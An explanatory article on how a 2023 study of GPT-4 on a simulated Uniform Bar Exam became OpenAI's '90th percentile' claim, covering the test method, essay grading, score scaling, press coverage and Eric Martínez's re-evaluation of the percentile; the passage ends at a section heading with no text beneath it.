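# How Daniel Martin Katz's bar exam study became GPT-4's "90th percentile" claim

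## What did Katz and his co-authors test, and what did they find?

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that writes by predicting the next piece of a text. The next day, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), the two-day licensing exam for lawyers in most US states, with about 297 points out of 400. They posted the paper on SSRN, where scholars share drafts before journals review them. OpenAI used their test in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released with the model, and placed the score "around the top 10% of test takers". That ranking, usually given as "the 90th percentile", became one of the best-known claims about GPT-4. Researchers have since disputed it, and people have used it to argue about how fast AI is improving and how it will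 affect lawyers' work.

The first author, Daniel Martin Katz, is a law professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology's Chicago-Kent College of Law. He and Michael Bommarito were both affiliated with CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, and with a company called 273 Ventures. The other two, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo, worked at Casetext, a legal AI company. Arredondo was its co-founder and chief innovation officer, according to Stanford Law School's article about the study, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). So at least two of the four had a business interest in showing that AI could do legal work.

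### The exam and its scoring

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the UBE, which has three parts. The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) consists of 200 multiple-choice questions on seven areas of law, with a little under two minutes for each. In the Multistate Essay Exam (MEE), candidates have three hours for six questions, each a page-long story followed by a few subquestions. In the Multistate Performance Test (MPT), they have 90 minutes to turn each of two bundles of documents into something a new lawyer might have to produce, such as a memo to a partner. The MPT doesn't test knowledge of the law, because each bundle contains all the statutes and cases the candidate needs.

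The MBE carries 200 of the 400 points, the MEE 120 and the MPT 80. States generally set no minimum for any one part, so a strong MBE can make up for weak essays. Each state sets its own pass mark for the total. Katz and colleagues listed marks from 260, in states such as Alabama and Minnesota, to 273 in Arizona. New York and Illinois required 266, and 18 states required 270. A few states have changed their marks since. Washington, one of those 18, lowered its mark to 260 for its last sitting of this version of the exam in February 2026, according to NCBE. About one candidate in five fails at the first attempt.

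These points are scaled. Some sittings are harder than others, so NCBE converts raw MBE marks into scaled scores that can be compared across sittings. For example, getting 62% of the questions right earns roughly 136 points, although 62% of 200 is only 124. States grade the essays and performance tasks themselves, mostly on a six-point scale, and those grades are then scaled to the MBE, as The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* explains. In effect, the points a candidate gets for an essay depend partly on how well everyone else did on theirs.

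Much of the later argument depends on the difference between a score and a percentile. A score counts points, while a percentile is the share of some group of people who scored lower, so it changes when the group changes. The same 297 points will rank higher among people retaking the exam after failing it than among first-time takers. States look only at the score when they decide whom to admit.

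### A near miss in December 2022

Katz and Bommarito had already tested an older model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, on the MBE, the multiple-choice part of the exam (Bommarito and Katz, 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*). In December 2022 they gave this GPT-3.5 model an NCBE practice MBE, trying seven kinds of prompt (the instructions sent with each question) over 107 practice exams. Asking the model to rank its three best answers worked best, though they could only guess why. With the best prompt and settings, the model got 50.3% of the questions right. Guessing would give 25%, and the human average was 68%.

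The model reached a passing rate in two subjects, Evidence and Torts, but scored only 35% in Criminal Law. Bommarito and Katz trained six versions on 200 more practice questions, and all six did worse than the original. But the correct answer was among the model's top two choices 71% of the time. This suggested to them that the model was losing marks because of confusing questions as well as gaps in its legal knowledge.

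They thought it "quite possible" that a model would pass "within the next 0-18 months", and one did in less than three. The forecast is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they said they had based it partly on anecdotes about GPT-4, and OpenAI already had a working version of GPT-4 that December. When they recalled the forecast in the March 2023 draft, they also described passing as "likely" rather than "quite possible".

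### How the GPT-4 test worked

OpenAI gave the authors access to an early version of GPT-4 before the launch. It did the same for experts in other fields, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *In January, ChatGPT Failed The Bar* (2023), a post on a law professors' blog. The authors put their questions zero-shot, which means that they showed the model no worked examples first. (On the other exams in the technical report, OpenAI's own staff did put worked examples in front of the multiple-choice questions.)

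For the MBE, Katz and his co-authors used a full-length practice exam that NCBE had put together from official past questions. A program sent GPT-4 the questions one at a time and marked the answers automatically. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) specified that they ran each combination of prompt and settings three times and reported the average of all the runs. This was stricter than their reporting in December, when the headline figure for GPT-3.5, 50%, came from the best combination. Comparing that 50% with GPT-4's 76% therefore compares a best result with an average one. On the March exam, the same GPT-3.5 model averaged 45.1%.

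The essays and performance tasks came from the real July 2022 bar exam, but the authors presented them differently. Human candidates get the whole question at once. The authors gave GPT-4 the story with one subquestion at a time, lightly reworded to form a complete sentence, because they had noticed that the models then gave more detailed answers. They split up the performance tasks in the same way, so a memo on four issues became four separate requests. They did the same for ChatGPT, which keeps the comparison between the two models fair, but the comparison with people is less exact. Both performance tasks were also too long for the public version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI supplied one that could take in about twice as much text.

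Another risk was contamination. If GPT-4's training data included the test questions, a good score might show little more than memory. In the published paper, Katz and colleagues added that they had worked with OpenAI to check each question. The method, which OpenAI described in an appendix, was to remove spaces and symbols, pick three random 50-character strings from each question and search the training data for an exact match. OpenAI reported 0% contamination for the bar exam.

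That is decent evidence that the training data didn't contain the exam's text word for word. It is weaker evidence against looser copies because, as OpenAI acknowledged, one changed character in a string is enough to prevent a match. OpenAI also didn't check the much smaller set of data it later used to fine-tune the model. Its table lists 400 bar exam questions, but the exam has 208 questions worth a total of 400 points.

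### The multiple-choice results

GPT-4 got 75.7% of the MBE questions right, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and 68.0% for the average human. In their abstract, Katz and his co-authors called this "a 26% increase over ChatGPT", meaning the difference of 26.5 percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-4 got about 54% more questions right than ChatGPT.

| Subject | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
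| Contracts | 88.1% | 48.5% | 70% |
| Evidence | 85.2% | 49.8% | 65% |
| Criminal Law and Procedure | 81.1% | 46.3% | 71% |
| Real Property | 79.7% | 67.8% | 65% |
| Constitutional Law | 69.4% | 54.2% | 72% |
| Torts | 64.9% | 43.2% | 71% |
| Civil Procedure | 61.1% | 34.9% | 59% |
| All subjects | 75.7% | 49.2% | 68.0% |

GPT-4 beat the human average in five subjects and fell short in Constitutional Law and Torts. Its lowest score was in Civil Procedure, which people also find hardest, and it still scored slightly above the human average there. It ranked the correct answer last of the four on roughly 15% of Torts questions, while in Contracts it had the correct answer in its top two almost 97% of the time. Katz and his co-authors said they didn't fully understand why the subjects differed so much.

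Any single row is weak evidence, because each subject has fewer than 30 questions and scores can change a lot between exams. GPT-3.5's score in Torts, for example, fell from 62% on the December practice exam to 45.7% on this one, though part of that drop comes from reporting an average instead of the best setting. The human column is also approximate. Its seven subject averages are the same ones Bommarito and Katz printed in December next to a different practice exam, so they show how people usually do in each subject, not how they did on these questions.

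### Grading the written answers

Because essays have no answer key, two of the authors, a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in several jurisdictions, read the models' answers and graded them out of six. They compared them with "representative good answers" written by real candidates and published by state bars. The bars describe these answers as neither average passing ones nor necessarily perfect.

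As a check, the authors showed samples of the answers to other people, whose assessments "met or exceeded" their own. They called these samples "blinded" in the March 2023 draft but "selected" in the published paper, where they added that they had debated each score and tried to be "somewhat conservative". They also acknowledged there that they could not reproduce NCBE's grading process, and invited readers to judge the answers for themselves, which critics later did.

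GPT-4's essays averaged 4.2 out of 6, and most states treat a 4 as passing. Its Evidence essay scored highest, at 5.0. The two essays below 4 were Trusts and Estates, at 3.9, and Civil Procedure, at 3.5. ChatGPT's essays averaged 3.0.

The Evidence question illustrates the difference between the two models. One part asked whether a police detective could testify as an expert on street gangs. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets four conditions for expert testimony. GPT-4 named all four and applied them to the detective. ChatGPT wrote a slightly longer answer but left out the first condition and discussed a rule that the question hadn't raised.

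GPT-4 also made mistakes, and Katz and his co-authors described the three subquestions they graded lowest. In one, GPT-4 had trouble working out who should get the assets of an invalid trust set up by a will. In another, about a case that a new party had joined, it gave the wrong answer on diversity jurisdiction, the power of federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states. In the third, it mishandled the Rule Against Perpetuities, which limits how far into the future someone can tie up property. Katz and his co-authors pointed out that human candidates also struggle with several of these topics, and the Rule Against Perpetuities is notorious among law students.

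They had expected the performance test to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays, because candidates must set aside any law they know and rely only on the documents provided. That seemed a poor fit for a model that had learned so much real law. GPT-4 scored 4.2 and 4.1 on the two tasks, and the authors were "somewhat surprised" at the quality. One task concerned an annulment involving two invented states, Franklin and Columbia. GPT-4 correctly concluded that Columbia's law applied and that a Franklin court could annul the marriage but not divide property outside Franklin. ChatGPT got both points wrong and averaged 2.8 over the two tasks.

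### Adding up to 297

| Part | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBE | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| MEE | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| MPT | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

The total of 297 is based on GPT-4's average MBE result. With the best prompt and settings, the total would be 298 or slightly more, and OpenAI published 298.

The MBE score of 157 reflects the kind of scaling applied to a human candidate's marks, since 75.7% of 200 would be 151 points. The written points fit a simple proportion instead, since 4.2/6 of 120 is 84 and 4.2/6 of 80 is 56. ChatGPT's written points fit the same calculation. A real candidate with the same written grades could have ended up with more or fewer points, depending on how other people's answers compared.

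This hardly affects whether GPT-4 passed. With 157 points from the MBE, it needed 116 of the 200 written points to reach Arizona's 273, the highest pass mark in the country. By the same proportion, that is an average grade of about 3.5, and the authors gave it 4.2. GPT-4 would have failed somewhere only if they had badly overrated its essays. The exact total is more sensitive to grading errors, since each tenth of a grade across the written half moves it by more than three points.

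Katz and his co-authors mainly claimed that GPT-4 had passed. They wrote that its score was "significantly in excess of the passing threshold for all UBE jurisdictions". It was 24 points above the highest threshold, while ChatGPT's score of 213 would have failed in every UBE jurisdiction. In the conclusion of the March 2023 draft, they went further and wrote that language models could now meet "the standard applied to human lawyers" in nearly all of the United States, but they dropped that sentence from the published version. In both versions, they warned that GPT-4 could still invent sources and misread facts, and that a human should stay involved in its use. Neither abstract gives a percentile, and the draft ranks GPT-4's total score against human candidates only in a footnote.

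## How did a footnote become OpenAI's headline?

In the footnote, Katz and his co-authors compared the two models' total scores with "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration", meaning a single sitting of the exam. On that chart, ChatGPT would be "below the 10th percentile" and GPT-4 would be "approaching the 90th percentile". They said the chart was "generally available online" but didn't name the state, month or year it came from.

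Without those details, a reader can't tell whom GPT-4 had outscored. NCBE publishes no official percentiles for the UBE, and the unofficial charts online vary. This was a minor problem in the draft, whose main claim was that GPT-4 had passed. OpenAI gave the ranking much more prominence and published it a day before the draft appeared.

### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI announced the model on a launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-4*. In the first paragraph, the company wrote that GPT-4 "exhibits human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks", and the one example it gave was the bar exam. It used the same example in the abstract of OpenAI's technical report. A separate product page, which OpenAI also had online on launch day, showed the two models' percentiles side by side. The wording varied from place to place:

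| Where | GPT-4 | ChatGPT or GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote in the March 2023 draft | "approaching the 90th percentile" | "below the 10th percentile" |
| Launch page | "around the top 10%" | "around the bottom 10%" |
| Technical report, abstract | "around the top 10%" | not mentioned |
| Technical report, introduction | "in the top 10%" | "in the bottom 10%" |
| Technical report, table of exam results | 298 / 400 (~90th) | 213 / 400 (~10th) |
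| Product page | 90th | 10th |

(The older model has two names here because OpenAI used ChatGPT for the results it labelled "GPT-3.5". Katz and his co-authors kept the two names apart, and their "GPT-3.5" was a slightly weaker model.)

OpenAI's own wording made the claim firmer before any journalist repeated it. A score approaching the 90th percentile is just outside the top 10%, so "around the top 10%" is a fair paraphrase but "in the top 10%" isn't. OpenAI used both within a few paragraphs of the same report, and wrote "in" again in the section on GPT-4's capabilities. On the product page, it dropped the "approximately" sign beside each number, although the line above the numbers called them "approximate percentiles".

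A caption in the technical report also made the 90th-percentile figure look more conservative than it was. Below a chart of the exam results, OpenAI wrote that "to be conservative" it had plotted the lower end of each range of percentiles. That makes sense for the AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit and which have only five possible grades. In AP Biology, GPT-4 got the top grade, but so did 15% of students, so its rank could have been anywhere from the 85th percentile to the 100th, and OpenAI plotted the 85th.

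OpenAI's table gave no such range for the bar exam, only "~90th". A reader who took the caption literally would conclude that GPT-4 had ranked at least that high. The footnote implies that it ranked lower, because it describes the score as approaching the 90th percentile.

OpenAI could have led with many other results from its 34-row table. GPT-4 did better on the verbal section of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, where it reached about the 99th percentile. It also did badly on some tests, ranking no higher than the 22nd percentile in AP English Literature and below the 5th in Codeforces programming contests.

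But the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was largest on the bar exam, where the score rose about 80 percentile points, from about the 10th percentile to about the 90th. On the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, it rose about 48, from about the 40th to about the 88th. OpenAI probably chose the bar exam as its example because of this larger gain and the exam's reputation for being hard.

### Where did the percentile come from?

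In an appendix to the technical report, OpenAI said it had generally worked out percentiles for the other exams from the latest available score distributions. It cited College Board figures for the SAT and the AP exams, a histogram of scores for the Biology Olympiad and a test-preparation company's table for the GRE. Two mathematics competitions had not yet published their 2022 scores, so OpenAI used two distributions from November 2021, reported a range of percentiles and warned that the uncertainty was probably large.

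OpenAI cited no source for its bar exam or LSAT percentiles. Anyone can look up official percentiles for the LSAT, but the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) has none, so OpenAI's general rule can't have worked for the UBE as it did for the SAT. Someone had to pick an unofficial chart, and readers needed to know which one.

In the report's appendix, OpenAI wrote that "our collaborators at CaseText and Stanford CodeX" ran the exam, and in the acknowledgements it thanked Arredondo, Katz, Bommarito and Gao by name for "conducting the simulated bar exam". On the launch page, it listed the same four people in a reference and directed readers to their paper for further analysis. A reader could follow that reference from OpenAI's claim to the footnote, but would find only an unnamed chart there.

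None of this establishes who calculated the percentile. OpenAI credited the four authors with running the exam, but that doesn't mean they ranked the result. OpenAI wrote about the exams in general: "We estimate and report the percentile each overall score corresponds to." Taken literally, that means OpenAI did the ranking itself.

It seems more likely that the authors looked up the scores and OpenAI adopted their answer. The figures match for both models, about the 10th percentile for one and about the 90th for the other, and OpenAI had left the rest of the bar exam to the authors. They also seem to have regarded the ranking as theirs. *Stellar or so-so?*, a VnExpress news report on the later dispute, says Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th-percentile finding. Still, OpenAI could have consulted the same chart independently, or a different one that gave a similar answer. The company could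 have settled the matter, but VnExpress reported that it did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

### Why 297 in one place and 298 in the other?

Katz and his co-authors reported a score of 297 for GPT-4, while OpenAI reported 298. Both reported 213 for ChatGPT, so they were almost certainly describing the same test.

The extra point probably comes from the MBE. Katz and colleagues based their 297 on GPT-4's average MBE result, and its best result would bring the total to 298 or slightly more. GPT-4 answered about 53 more MBE questions correctly than ChatGPT and scored 41 points higher, or roughly one point for every 1.3 questions, so one or two more correct answers out of 200 would add a point.

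If this explanation is right, OpenAI's table compares GPT-4's best result with ChatGPT's 213, a total based on its average. That would slightly exaggerate the gap between them, but not by enough to matter when the gap is 85 points.

Another possibility is that the model changed. Katz and colleagues wrote in the draft's abstract that they had tested "a preliminary version of GPT-4", and OpenAI was still updating the model in the weeks before the launch. For the exams it ran itself, OpenAI used a version from 1 March for the multiple-choice questions and one from 23 February for the written questions. Someone could have rerun the MBE on a newer version and scored a point higher.

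Whichever explanation is correct, the difference is too small to affect the argument about the percentile. It mainly helps trace where later writers got their information. Those who gave 297 usually got it from the paper, and those who gave 298 got it from OpenAI, directly or indirectly.

### Who stood to gain?

Casetext, where two of the four authors worked, had recently launched an AI legal assistant called CoCounsel. When GPT-4 came out, the company confirmed that CoCounsel ran on it, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). So the exam result also advertised a product that Casetext was selling to lawyers. In June 2023, about three months later, Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal research service Westlaw, agreed to buy Casetext for $650 million.

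OpenAI was also selling a product. It used the same launch page, below the bar exam result, to offer GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and list prices for developers who wanted to build on it.

This isn't evidence that anyone inflated the percentile. Katz and his co-authors' ties to Casetext were public, including in OpenAI's acknowledgements, and they put GPT-4's written answers online so that other people could grade them. There is also no sign that the ranking itself made Casetext more valuable, since a legal assistant that runs on a model able to pass the bar exam is easy to sell whether the model scored in the 90th percentile or the 70th. But OpenAI and Casetext, the two companies best placed to check the figure before the launch, both benefited from a high one, and neither published the chart it came from.

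### How the press and the profession repeated it

Some of the first reports took the ranking directly from OpenAI. On launch day, Fortune (2023) wrote that, according to the company, GPT-4's score "put it in the top 10% of test takers". Fortune kept the word "simulated" when describing the exam but left out "around". LawNext, a legal technology site, wrote "around the top 10%" in its article and "among" the top 10% in its headline.

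Forbes went further that day with a headline that GPT-4 "Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar". It stated the claim with more certainty and compared GPT-4 with lawyers, whereas the draft and OpenAI had both compared it with test takers. Most people who sit the bar exam are recent law graduates, and some of them fail and never become lawyers.

Some outlets covered the result without relying on the percentile. Above the Law, a legal news site, led with GPT-4 passing every section and suggested in its headline that this might "finally kill the bar exam". The Volokh Conspiracy introduced the new paper by reprinting its abstract, which gives the total score but no percentile.

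ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, stayed closest to the footnote. In *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, it reported that GPT-4's score "approaches the 90th percentile of test-takers" and attributed this to Katz and Bommarito. The article's web address contains the words "in 90th percentile". Web addresses often preserve an earlier headline, so an editor may have noticed the difference and corrected it. The article also made the small mistake of saying that GPT-4 took all sections of the July 2022 exam, when only the essays and performance tasks came from that sitting.

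Fortune credited OpenAI with the ranking and ABA Journal credited the researchers, but there was probably only one calculation, so the second report didn't confirm the first. Someone who read both could easily have thought that the company and the academics had each worked out the ranking independently.

The researchers' own institutions were less careful than the ABA Journal. The day after the launch, the Illinois Institute of Technology, where Katz teaches, announced that GPT-4 had done well enough "to place in the 90th percentile". On 19 April, Stanford Law School, the home of CodeX, described the model as "scoring in the 90th percentile". An article on the legal publishing site JD Supra used the same phrase and gave the total as 298, which suggests that its writer took at least some details from OpenAI's version.

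The change from "approaching" to "in" makes little difference, since the gap between the 89th percentile and the 90th is one test taker in a hundred. OpenAI did more damage by leaving the reference to the chart out of both the launch page and the technical report, because that reference was the only clue that the ranking depended on one particular sitting of the exam. Journalists who relied on those documents had no reason to ask which sitting it was.

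Some accounts also applied the percentile to the wrong score. The Illinois Institute of Technology wrote that GPT-4 had "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam", above an average of 68 percent, and that this put it in the 90th percentile. Those percentages are for the MBE alone, but the footnote's percentile was for the total score. An article in The Bar Examiner, NCBE's magazine, also applied the 90th percentile to the MBE alone.

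Taking an MBE percentile as a ranking for the whole exam would overstate GPT-4's performance and hide how much weaker its essays were. States scale the written scores to the MBE, so GPT-4's 157 points on the MBE half and 140 on the written half represent quite different positions among the candidates. The mistake appeared even in the magazine of the organization that writes the exam.

Katz and his co-authors published the final version of their paper in April 2024. In the main text, they gave no percentile for the whole exam and mentioned only GPT-4's "high MBE percentile", without a number, to explain why the model could have passed with much weaker essays. OpenAI left its comparison online. A copy of its *GPT-4* product page archived that month still lists the Uniform Bar Exam first among the tests on which GPT-4 had beaten ChatGPT "by scoring in higher approximate percentiles among test-takers".

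## Was GPT-4 really in the 90th percentile?

GPT-4's score was close to the 90th percentile of people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019, but it ranked much lower in every other group that Eric Martínez compared it with. Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree from Harvard, posted a draft of *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* about two months after GPT-4's launch, and *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published the final version in March 2024. The published paper put GPT-4 at around the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and the 62nd percentile of first-time takers.

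### Who was on the February chart?

The UBE has no official percentiles, so candidates who want to know their rank usually use charts from Illinois, which ran its own, similar exam until 2019 and published the percentile for each score. On the February 2019 chart, 290 points is the 85th percentile and 300 is the 90th. A score of 297 or 298 is therefore at about the 89th percentile, which fits the footnote's "approaching the 90th percentile". A Reuters report reprinted by VnExpress also gives February 2019 as the authors' benchmark.

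Martínez found that ChatGPT's 213 points would be only about the 2nd percentile, but OpenAI published "~10th". Anyone who had looked up 213 on the same chart would have seen the lower number, so it seems more likely that someone at OpenAI changed the footnote's "below the 10th percentile" to "~10th". This is further evidence that the rankings came from the authors.

Most law students graduate in the spring and take the exam in July, and those who fail can try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeat takers. Repeat takers do much worse than first-time takers; in February 2023, 35% of them passed in the state, compared with 62% of first-time takers. As a result, the middle candidate had about 264 points on the February 2019 chart and about 282 on the July 2018 chart. GPT-4 scored 34 points above the middle February candidate but only 16 above the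 middle July candidate, so it would rank at about the 68th percentile in July.

July is also the more natural comparison because the essays and performance tasks that GPT-4 answered came from a July exam, and because most people take the exam in July. According to The Bar Examiner's *2019 Statistics*, 46,370 of 68,305 candidates did so that year. If the two Illinois charts were typical of the country, a score of 298 would beat roughly 75% of everyone who takes the exam in a year. So "the top 10% of test takers" overstates GPT-4's rank even if "test takers" includes the February group.

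### Was it simply the latest chart?

The choice of February 2019 may have been innocent, since that was the most recent chart available in early 2023. The Bar Examiner's *33 UBE Jurisdictions* shows that Illinois was due to adopt the UBE in July 2019, and Martínez says the state then stopped publishing its charts.

Exam-preparation websites also pointed people towards it. JD Advising's *How to Interpret Your Bar Exam Score Report* used the February 2019 chart as its example, and the company's *Understanding Your UBE Results* listed a score of 300 as "approximately 90th percentile". In *UBE Percentiles*, the company assured readers that the numbers "do not change drastically between administrations".

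This is probably what happened, but it doesn't make February a good comparison. The July 2018 chart was only seven months older, and people who followed the exam knew well that the two sittings differed. In MBE Tutorial's *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), a tutor pointed out that an MBE score of 140 was in the 49th percentile in July 2018 and the 73rd in February 2019, and that a gap between July and February was usual. National pass rates differed too, at 46% in February and 64% in July of 2019, and 41% and 60% in 2018, according to The Bar Examiner's *2018 Statistics*.

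### Ranking GPT-4 among first-time takers

Even the July group includes repeat takers, who make up about 23% of July candidates nationally and average 16 points lower on the MBE than first-time takers. Martínez preferred to compare GPT-4 with first-time takers only, so that people who fail and retake the exam aren't counted more than once. Because some of the publicity had compared GPT-4 with lawyers, he also estimated its rank among those who passed.

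| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | MBE | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois, 2019) | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July takers (Illinois, 2018) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. No such chart exists for first-time takers, so Martínez had to estimate the other two rows. He assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is determined by its mean and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean.

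For the mean, he started with NCBE's figure of 143.8 points for first-time takers on the MBE. States scale the written half to the MBE, so he assumed the same mean there and added the two together to get 287.6. For the standard deviation, he used the pass mark and first-time pass rate in New York, the state with the most candidates:

standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) ÷ z

Here z is the pass mark's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The share of people who fail determines z. If half of all test takers failed, the pass mark would be at the mean and z would be zero.

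His results imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. They put GPT-4's score of 298 at the 62nd percentile, 10.4 points above the mean. On a bell curve, the 62nd percentile is about 0.305 standard deviations above the mean, and 10.4 divided by 0.305 is about 34.

To rank GPT-4 among people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. He estimated that this was 31 of every 100 first-time takers. GPT-4 had outscored 62 of the 100, including those 31, so it outscored 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. His abstract instead puts it at the 48th percentile. One of his tables gives that percentile for a score of 300, so he probably read the wrong row.

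The estimate that GPT-4 scored in the 62nd percentile of first-time takers could be wrong by several points, but not by enough to put it in the 90th. The standard deviation of 34 points is open to question, because Martínez combined a national mean with one state's pass rate, but changing it makes little difference. A standard deviation of 30 would put GPT-4 in the 64th percentile, and 40 would put it in the 60th. The mean matters more. If first-time takers averaged five points less than he assumed, GPT-4 would be in the 67th percentile. For GPT-4 to reach the 90th, they would have to average about 254, which is too low to pass in any UBE state.

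The estimates for people who passed are less reliable. With a pass mark of 260, the lowest in use, GPT-4 would be slightly above the middle of the group. Martínez calls these people "qualified attorneys", but he left out everyone who passed on a later attempt, whose scores would probably have lowered the average.

The 15th percentile for writing is the least reliable figure in the table. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. Some of them would have passed thanks to a good MBE score. GPT-4 outscored them on the written half, so its real rank among those who passed was probably higher. Martínez called the assumption "implausible", though he expected the errors on the two halves to balance out.

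He also doubts that any bar exam percentile is a good measure of ability, because candidates need only pass and have little reason to aim higher. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he compared them to someone who has to run a seven-minute mile for a military fitness test and doesn't train to run faster.

### Repeating the multiple-choice test

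The rankings so far all depend on GPT-4's score of 298 being correct. Martínez checked the MBE half of that score by rerunning the test. He bought the official practice questions and used the same two prompts as Katz and his co-authors, one that asked for an explanation with each answer and one that didn't. He also tried more settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, and did 50 runs instead of their 18.

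GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% in the original study. Martínez declared no financial interest, so this is good independent evidence that the MBE result was real.

Changing the temperature or switching between the two prompts made no significant difference, but a bigger change in prompting did. With only the words "Please answer the following question" before each question, GPT-4 scored 70.9%. When Martínez used the best settings and added several sample questions with worked answers, it scored 79.5%. He converted those results to 150 and 164 points, which put GPT-4 in the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time takers on the MBE.

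The higher figure is arguably a fairer match for GPT-4's other exam results, since OpenAI used worked examples for the multiple-choice questions on those exams. But even with that figure and the same written score, GPT-4's total would rise only to 304, which is about the 75th percentile on the July chart, not the 90th.

### How reliable were the essay grades?

Martínez had three objections to how two of the authors had graded the written half.

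First, Katz and his coauthors didn't report using a rubric. NCBE gives official graders detailed guidelines and a list of the points that each question is meant to raise. Katz and his coauthors compared GPT-4's answers with good answers from Maryland, but nobody outside the state's bar examiners knows their grades. An essay that looks as good as one of those answers could deserve a 4 or a 6.

Second, the authors were experts in law but didn't report any training in grading bar exams. Third, they knew they were grading a model. Official graders first grade a set of 30 essays blind and compare their grades, so that they agree on what each grade means before they start on the rest. The outside reviewers who looked at samples presumably had no rubric or training either.

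Martínez also found GPT-4's essay grades surprisingly high, given its results on other written exams. It reached only about the 54th percentile on GRE Writing, for example, no better than GPT-3.5. This comparison is weaker evidence of generous grading, because bar exam essays mostly test whether candidates can spot legal issues and apply rules to them.

In the published paper, Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their process differed from NCBE's, but argued that their precautions made it unlikely that any error was large enough to change their "ultimate conclusions". They also argued that GPT-4 would probably pass even with a much lower written score. This is convincing as a defence of the pass, and Martínez agreed that the grades would have to be wildly wrong to overturn it.

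The percentile is much more sensitive to grading errors than the passing result. With an average grade of 3.5, GPT-4 would still pass everywhere, but its total would be about 273, and its rank among first-time takers would fall from the 62nd percentile to about the 33rd. Even small errors matter, because many candidates have scores close to GPT-4's. Martínez gave the example of losing nine points on the written half, or about a quarter of a grade per answer. GPT-4 would then fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th on that half, and from the 62nd to about the 52nd overall.

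GPT-4's written score could also be too low, because Katz and his coauthors didn't scale its grades against other candidates' as a state would. If their two graders would have given an average first-time taker's essays a 3.8, GPT-4's 4.2 should have earned it more than that person's 143.8 points, and its writing would rank above the middle instead of in the 42nd percentile. They didn't report grading ordinary human answers in the same way, so nobody can tell whether the score is too low. Martínez used their 140 points in all his estimates for the written half, so those could be too low as well.

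### Katz and Bommarito's reply

Reuters reported on Martínez's draft on 31 May 2023. Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile. According to the report in VnExpress, they called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with people who took the exam before the pandemic, when law students may have been better prepared. They acknowledged that the evidence for the second reason was anecdotal.

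Neither reason answers the objection about February. The July 2018 chart also predates the pandemic, and it puts GPT-4 in the 68th percentile.

It isn't clear which essay scores Katz and his coauthors threw out. Their average of 4.2 covers all six essays, including the 5.0 for Evidence. They may have meant that outside reviewers gave some answers higher grades, but that they used their own grades instead. But GPT-4 would have needed 320 points to reach the 90th percentile on the July chart, 22 more than OpenAI reported. To gain all 22 points from the written half, it would have needed an average grade of about 4.9, and Evidence was the only answer they graded that highly.

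Katz and Bommarito also told Reuters they would "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. Katz and colleagues listed Martínez's draft in that version's references but didn't discuss the choice between February and July in the main text. OpenAI declined to comment to Tech Brew (2024) and didn't immediately respond to Fast Company Middle East.

### How far did the correction spread?

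The Reuters report came out only 11 weeks after GPT-4's launch, but the correction got more attention after a journal published it. In April 2024, Tech Brew reported that GPT-4 was in the 69th percentile of July takers, and the New York State Bar Association ran its article on why the score might not be so impressive. The next month, Live Science published *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, adding in the headline that "it didn't even break the 70th percentile".

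Some of these articles introduced new mistakes. Live Science wrote that GPT-4's essays were in the 15th percentile of first-time takers, but Martínez estimated the 42nd percentile for that group and the 15th for people who had passed. Fast Company Middle East wrote that he had replicated the full score of 297, although he had repeated only the MBE.

In September 2026, the website of the Illinois Institute of Technology, Katz's university, still had the 2023 announcement that put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam*, a leaderboard for AI models, listed GPT-4 with a "score" of 0.900, apparently because someone had mistaken the percentile for a score. GPT-4 got 298 points out of 400, which would be 0.745. A score of 0.900 would be 360 points, enough to beat more than 99% of the July test takers in Illinois.

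## What did the figure show about AI progress and lawyers' work?

People used GPT-4's bar exam result to argue that AI was improving very quickly, and some asked whether it would replace lawyers. The first argument mostly holds after Martínez's correction, because GPT-4 still scored far higher than ChatGPT. But even a 90th percentile score would have been weak evidence that AI would replace lawyers, and Katz himself rejected that argument.

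### From the bottom 10% to the top 10%

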